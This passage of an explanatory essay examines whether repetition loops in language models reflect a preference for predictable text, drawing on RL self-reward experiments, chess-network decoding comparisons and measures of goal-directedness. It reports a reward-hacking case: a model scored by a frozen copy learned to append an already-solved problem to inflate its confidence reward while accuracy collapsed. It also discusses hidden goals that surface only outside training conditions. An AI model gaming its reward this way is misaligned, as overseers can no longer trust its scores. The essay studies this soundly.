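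He and colleagues explain both phases by a process they call sharpening, in which training amplifies whatever the model already favoured. A standard result in reinforcement learning shows how. If a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, the ideal end result is

P(new) ∝ P(old) × exp(reward / β).

When the reward is the log-probability of the whole text under the starting model, the trained model's probability for a text becomes proportional to P(old) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1, the power is 11, and a coin's chance of heads rises from 60% to 98.9%. Training of this kind changes the weights so that sampling from the model comes close to searching for the most probable text. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became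 more confident in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was right.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, saw the most extreme repetition. They expected an entropy reward to be dangerous for a model that already repeated itself, and tried it on one such model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After a few updates, the model produced the same character whatever the prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-3B did well at first, then declined steadily and tended to give longer answers.

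The type of failure matched the reward, which is better evidence than collapse alone that the model was responding to predictability. In tests by both Zhao and colleagues and He and colleagues, rewarding the product of probabilities led to short answers, and rewarding the average log-probability led to long ones. Collapse alone doesn't show that predictability was the cause, since training can break a model in other ways. Qwen2.5-3B's output also degenerated badly when Zhao and colleagues gave it random rewards of 0 or 1.

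A reward for confidence doesn't always produce loops. Self-certainty, for example, reduced repetition, at least at first. Qwen2.5-1.5B originally responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems. After training with self-certainty as the only reward, it wrote much less gibberish and solved 71.1%, compared with 74.7% after training on correct answers. The drop in repetition is a little puzzling, because self-certainty should also be very high in a loop, where nearly every token in the vocabulary has a tiny probability. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that self-certainty is less biased towards long texts, which might be the reason.

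Self-certainty also produced the closest match to the preference hypothesis, though without a loop. In one run, Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score answers. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began appending an extra problem, already solved, to its answers. The added text was easy to predict, so it raised the average confidence, but accuracy on the real problem collapsed. This did not happen when the scorer changed along with the model.

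*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines why training on many problems at once is worse than training on a few. In the extreme, a model that rewards itself collapses to giving the same answer to every problem. The updates from different problems partly share a direction, and the shared parts add up. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and putting it back caused it. This suggests that collapse is partly a side effect of how updates combine, not simply the result of the model finding the easiest text for each problem.

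### Would the repetition survive pure sampling?

The repetition would probably appear under sampling too. The models wrote their training answers by sampling, so greedy decoding didn't create it. More importantly, a reward for low entropy changes the learned probabilities, and the model can bring its entropy close to zero only by becoming nearly certain of each token. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative has the rest, the entropy is about 0.008 nats. Pure sampling would then pick the alternative about once in a thousand steps, so the choice of decoding rule would hardly matter.

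The published accuracy scores don't test this directly. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, and He and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95. A clean test would be to sample from the collapsed models at a temperature of 1 with no truncation and count the loops.

Low entropy is also different from repetition. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how entropy often falls very low even when the reward depends only on correct answers. A model with such low entropy may write nearly the same solution every time without repeating any line within it.

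Rewards for correct answers can also teach a model to make its later text easier in a useful way. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model that reasons in writing has to break a question into parts that it will find easier to solve. Such a model chooses its words partly for their effect on what comes next, but it is rewarded for correct answers, and repeating itself usually doesn't help it reach them.

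Reinforcement learning can't explain the loops in GPT-2 and Pythia, which learned only from fixed text, with no reward for anything they wrote.

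## Can a fault that a decoding change removes have reflected a goal?

A language model often stops looping when someone replaces greedy decoding with pure sampling, even though its weights stay the same. Someone might conclude that the loops never reflected a goal, because a goal would be somewhere in the weights and so would survive a change to a rule outside the network. By this reasoning, GPT-2 Large cannot have preferred predictable text, because it looped in only 0.22% of passages under pure sampling.

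That may be true of GPT-2 Large, but the argument does not establish it, because the same reasoning would also show that a chess program does not aim to win.

### A chess network that plays badly when it samples

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network can also play without the search. It gives every legal move a probability, much as a language model does with tokens, and a decoding rule picks one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) compares two such rules in a tournament. The network's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, was 2268 when it always played its most probable move and 1367 when it drew moves at random according to their probabilities. With a gap of 900 points, the stronger player should score over 99% of the points.

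Sampling weakens play so much because one bad move can lose a game. Suppose the network always ranks a good move first but gives blunders a total probability of 5% on each move. Greedy decoding never blunders, while sampling gets through 40 moves without a blunder only 13% of the time.

Removing a behavior by changing the decoding rule does not show that the behavior never reflected a goal. A new decoding rule can mostly stop a chess-playing network from winning, yet the moves the network ranks first clearly serve winning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) even reports that in some positions the network looks ahead to future moves internally.

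Leela's network is an imperfect example because it learned to win only indirectly. It was trained to predict how often the search would visit each move, so some of its probability goes to moves that the search tried and rejected. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a Leela network further on the results of games against itself, which rewards winning directly. Without an extra term to keep its probabilities spread out, the network collapsed onto a single line of play. The training had not rewarded predictability, so very predictable behaviour can also come from an unrelated goal.

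A language model's probabilities, unlike a chess network's, estimate how often people would write each token, so pure sampling should reproduce human text if the estimates are right. This makes pure sampling better evidence about a language model than about Leela. But it can still remove wanted behaviour along with the loops. When Chen and Wang used pure sampling for structured output from Llama-3.1-8B, no loops reached the length limit, but the average share of requested items that the model produced fell from 66% to 47%. The argument that a behaviour cannot have reflected a goal if a decoding change removes it would also imply that the model had never aimed to complete the lists.

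A decoding change can also make a goal seem to appear. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict the next character in records of human chess games, with no reward for winning. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, it played at a rating of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the best move can be the most common one even if most players miss it. If 30% of players find it and the other 70% split evenly among ten worse moves, greedy decoding plays the best move every time.

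In positions from its games, the network chose a strong engine's top move 29.6% of the time at that temperature, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. It had learned to imitate weak players, and the decoding rule turned its modest tendency to choose good moves into much stronger play.

### What counts as a goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. It is easy to describe a repetition loop this way, but saying "the model prefers predictable text" is useful only if it predicts something that "the model copies from its context" does not.

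*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse could learn this, it would start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so reducing the flow of water is not its goal.

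This suggests an experiment on loops. A program could insert a hard-to-predict sentence every time the model repeats itself, so that repetition no longer leads to predictable text. If the model repeats itself to get predictable text, it should stop once the context has made clear that repetition triggers the insertions. The insertions would also disrupt copying, so a control should insert the same sentences at random times.

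By this definition, a network with frozen weights usually isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues say this of systems trained by reinforcement learning, which would pursue something else only after retraining. They count the training process as the agent. Similarly, a thermostat alone wouldn't adapt to a heater that cools the room, but the thermostat and its designers together would. A language model with frozen weights might partly qualify, because it can adapt to information in its context. Pretraining doesn't qualify as an agent that seeks predictable text, because the model's choices don't affect the text it has to predict.

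MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is the average of

log P(action, if the system pursues the goal) − log(1/n).

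For example, a mouse that has two options and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The score depends heavily on the decoding rule. Suppose the goal of the program is to produce heads, and it correctly gives heads a probability of 0.6 at every flip of a biased coin. It scores 0.02 per flip under pure sampling and 0.69, the highest possible score, under greedy decoding, although its probabilities are the same in both cases and it is only a good predictor.

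MacDermott and colleagues warn about this kind of result. Any deterministic system can get the maximum score if its supposed goal is to do what it does, so we would learn little by measuring a language model against its own text. In their experiments with a simulated grid, the score fell towards zero as they made more of the moves random, so adding randomness lowers the score whether the goal is real or imagined.

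### Does the goal belong to the network or to the decoder?

Only the network and the decoding rule together produce text, so perhaps any goal belongs to the pair. Beam search is the best case for this view. In the song-lyrics example, it chose "Portuguese" over the more probable "Spanish" because a very probable token came next. If the later probabilities had been different, it would have chosen differently. A network with beam search therefore literally aims at predictable text, and its loops can reflect that aim. But the aim comes from the people who wrote the search, and replacing the search removes it. Greedy decoding doesn't have this aim, because it picks each token by that token's probability alone.

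Attributing goals to the pair has odd consequences, though. Chen and Wang point out that the widely used transformers library applies the temperature before the nucleus threshold by default, while llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, applies the threshold first. Suppose that a loop's next token has a learned probability of 0.85, the temperature is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.9. Applying the temperature first makes that token the only possible choice, while applying the threshold first leaves others available. It is hard to believe that swapping these two steps changes what the system is trying to do.

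The boundary between network and decoder is also partly a matter of convention. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) describes AutoDeco, which adds small components to a network that predict a suitable temperature and nucleus threshold for each token. If such a model avoided a loop by raising its own temperature, the change would be in both the decoding and the network.

Looking only at the network doesn't settle everything either, because its parts can give conflicting results, and its most probable output may not reveal all of them. Sandmann and colleagues found many chess puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network ranked the winning move first and later layers replaced it with a safer one. In 97% of a large set of these cases, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher for the winning move than for the safer one. When the researchers steered the network away from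 safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

The network is still the right place to look for any preference that might cause repetition loops, because a preference from training could affect the output only through the learned probabilities.

### What each decoding change can reveal

Some decoding changes give much better evidence about the learned probabilities than others. The table ranks them from most to least informative about a preference for predictable text.

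| Decoding rule | What it does with the learned probabilities | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | Follows them exactly | Few loops count against a strong preference |
| Lower temperature or tighter truncation | Exaggerates the differences between them | New loops may need only a moderate lean |
| Greedy decoding | Uses only the top rank | Loops may come from a slight lean or none |
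| Penalties and n-gram blocking | Lowers them for repeats, whatever made them high | Almost nothing about the cause |

In Holtzman and colleagues' test, pure sampling from GPT-2 Large produced no more loops than human text contains. A preference strong enough to make loops ten times as common would have been obvious, so this is good evidence against a strong preference for loops, at least in short continuations of web pages.

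A weak one is harder to exclude. Take the earlier example in which 60% of people continue a text with A and 40% with B, and the text after B is easier to predict by a total of 40 nats. If a model multiplies the odds of each continuation by e^κ for every nat that it saves later, the odds of B are

(0.4 / 0.6) × e^(40κ).

With κ = 0.012, the probability of B rises from 40% to 52%. Under pure sampling, this shift is easy to miss unless someone knows how often people choose B. Under greedy decoding, the model goes from always choosing A to always choosing B. But it would also always choose B if 52% of people did and the model had no preference. Greedy decoding can therefore reveal a slight lean without showing whether it came from the model's preference or from how often people choose B.

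Loops that survive pure sampling show that something is wrong with the learned probabilities. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, with prompts for reasoning, lists and structured output, Qwen3-4B looped in 37 of 500 outputs under pure sampling. The newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B looped in only 1 of 200. A preference for predictable text in the smaller model and an overactive tendency to copy would explain these results equally well.

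The same test shows why the most effective remedy is not the most informative. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 78 of the 500 outputs. A mild multiplicative penalty reduced this to 24, fewer than under pure sampling. But the penalty would have reduced repetition whatever its cause, so its success doesn't show what the cause was.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

One sign that a system has a goal is that it gets back on course after a disturbance. A model that prefers predictable text should therefore drift back towards it after someone interrupts a loop, though not necessarily into the same loop.

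He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied how a model recovers from other disturbances (*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*). They gave a model trained on Wikipedia the start of an article, followed by one of four long passages: human text, the model's own text, human text with the words shuffled, or random words. The model then continued by pure sampling. It wrote fairly good text even after the shuffled words, and its text had some basic grammatical structure even after the random ones. Continuations of intact human text scored 6% to 10% higher on overlap with real articles than continuations of shuffled text, and this gap shrank as the model wrote more.

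He and colleagues found that replacing human text with the model's own made a difference of only about 1%, and that the difference did not grow with the length of the passage. This weakens Welleck and colleagues' suggestion that small errors build up when a model continues its own text. It is also not what we would expect if the model steadily steered towards easier text. However, He and colleagues used fairly short passages and did not test repeated ones, so models might still fail to recover from loops.

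Some evidence suggests that loops come back after they are interrupted. LoopGuard had to intervene several times per output on average, and when Lee and colleagues replaced the tokens where a greedy loop began, the model often looped again. Greedy decoding could explain both results without any preference on the model's part. A better test would be to interrupt the loop, delete the earlier copies, continue with pure sampling, and check whether the model then produces other easy text. It is unclear whether anyone has done this.

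#### Giving up a likelier token for easier text later

The most direct sign of a preference for easier text would be a model that gives a common continuation too low a probability because hard text follows it. Testing for this requires knowing the true probability of each continuation. In part of their study, He and colleagues trained a small model on text written by a larger one, so the larger model's probabilities were the true ones. Researchers could use the same setup to find continuations to which the small model gives too high a probability and check whether easier text follows them.

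Evidence that a model prefers predictable text would have to separate that preference from ordinary learning errors. Pipis and colleagues found that student reasoning models loop more than their teachers, but they attribute the difference to how hard the current step is to learn. If a model preferred predictable text, its choice among steps that are equally easy to learn and equally free of repetition would still depend on how hard the later text is to predict. It is unclear whether anyone has made this comparison.

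#### Compensating for a known sampler

A system that aims at a result should compensate for disturbances it can anticipate. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of a token's odds, so for a token to be sampled 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), the model must give it odds of 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. A model with the goal of producing predictable text, and with information that its temperature was high, would have a reason to sharpen its probabilities like this. A model that only predicts human text would not.

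To do this, the model would need to know its temperature. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes asking Gemini Pro 1.0, an old Google model, to estimate its own. The model first replied that it had no specific temperature. When told that it did, it replied that it had no direct access to the value. A newer model might do better, or might infer a high temperature from odd words in its own text. Researchers could state different temperatures in otherwise identical prompts and compare the model's output probabilities, but it is unclear whether anyone has.

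Compensation would not prove that the model has the goal while it is writing, because the model could have learned a fixed habit of compensating for the sampler used in its training. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that some reinforcement learning methods produce systems that work around changes made to their chosen actions, while other methods ignore the changes.

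#### Near-repeats after a penalty

The slight variations that appear when a penalty blocks an exact copy can result from arithmetic alone, though they can look like an attempt to get round the penalty. Suppose the loop's next token has a probability of 0.97, a variant of it has 0.02, and all other tokens together have 0.01. A penalty of 10 divides the first token's odds by about 22,000. The variant's probability then rises to about 67% because it was the runner-up.

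The penalty acts after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network could only respond later, to the altered text. A useful test would therefore predict the rate of near-repeats from the unpenalised probabilities and check whether the actual rate is higher after the first variation. Chen and Wang's counts of near-repeats do not include this comparison.

#### Loops of random tokens

Xu and colleagues found that repetition reinforces itself even in strings of random tokens. This favours copying as the explanation for the early rise in the probability of repetition. Just after the first copy of a random string, ordinary text is probably still easier to predict than another copy, so a preference for predictable text would not lead the model to repeat the string. After many copies the string is very predictable, and both explanations imply that the model will keep repeating it.

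Another version would give the model two equally predictable continuations at once, with several copies of a random string and a list that counts upwards in its context. A model that tends to copy should continue the string more often than the list, whereas one that prefers predictable text should continue each about equally often, provided that the text after each continuation is also equally predictable. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

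### Could the goal appear only outside training conditions?

A model might match the frequencies of human text when the context resembles its training text but seek predictable text in other contexts, perhaps thousands of tokens into its own reasoning. Pretraining would not correct this, because it never tests the model in those other contexts. MacDermott and colleagues caution that their measure describes a system only under the conditions where it is applied, and that the score can change with those conditions. Short continuations of web pages are close to GPT-2's training text, so the lack of loops in them can't rule out a goal that appears only in less familiar contexts.

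Explanations that don't involve a hidden goal also predict more faults in unfamiliar conditions. A network has to extrapolate when a sentence appears for the fiftieth time, and it can make errors in long reasoning without any goal. Anyone who proposes a hidden goal therefore has to specify the conditions that trigger it and predict something besides loops. Text that already repeats itself would be a poor trigger to propose, because self-reinforcement is enough to explain why the repetition continues.

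GPT-2 is a poor place to look for a hidden preference for predictable text. Its greedy loops began within 200 tokens of ordinary human text, and pure sampling under the same conditions produced no excess of loops. Long reasoning and structured output from newer models are better places to look. If those models have such a preference, other kinds of predictable text, such as stock phrases and simple counting, should also be too common, even in passages that do not repeat.
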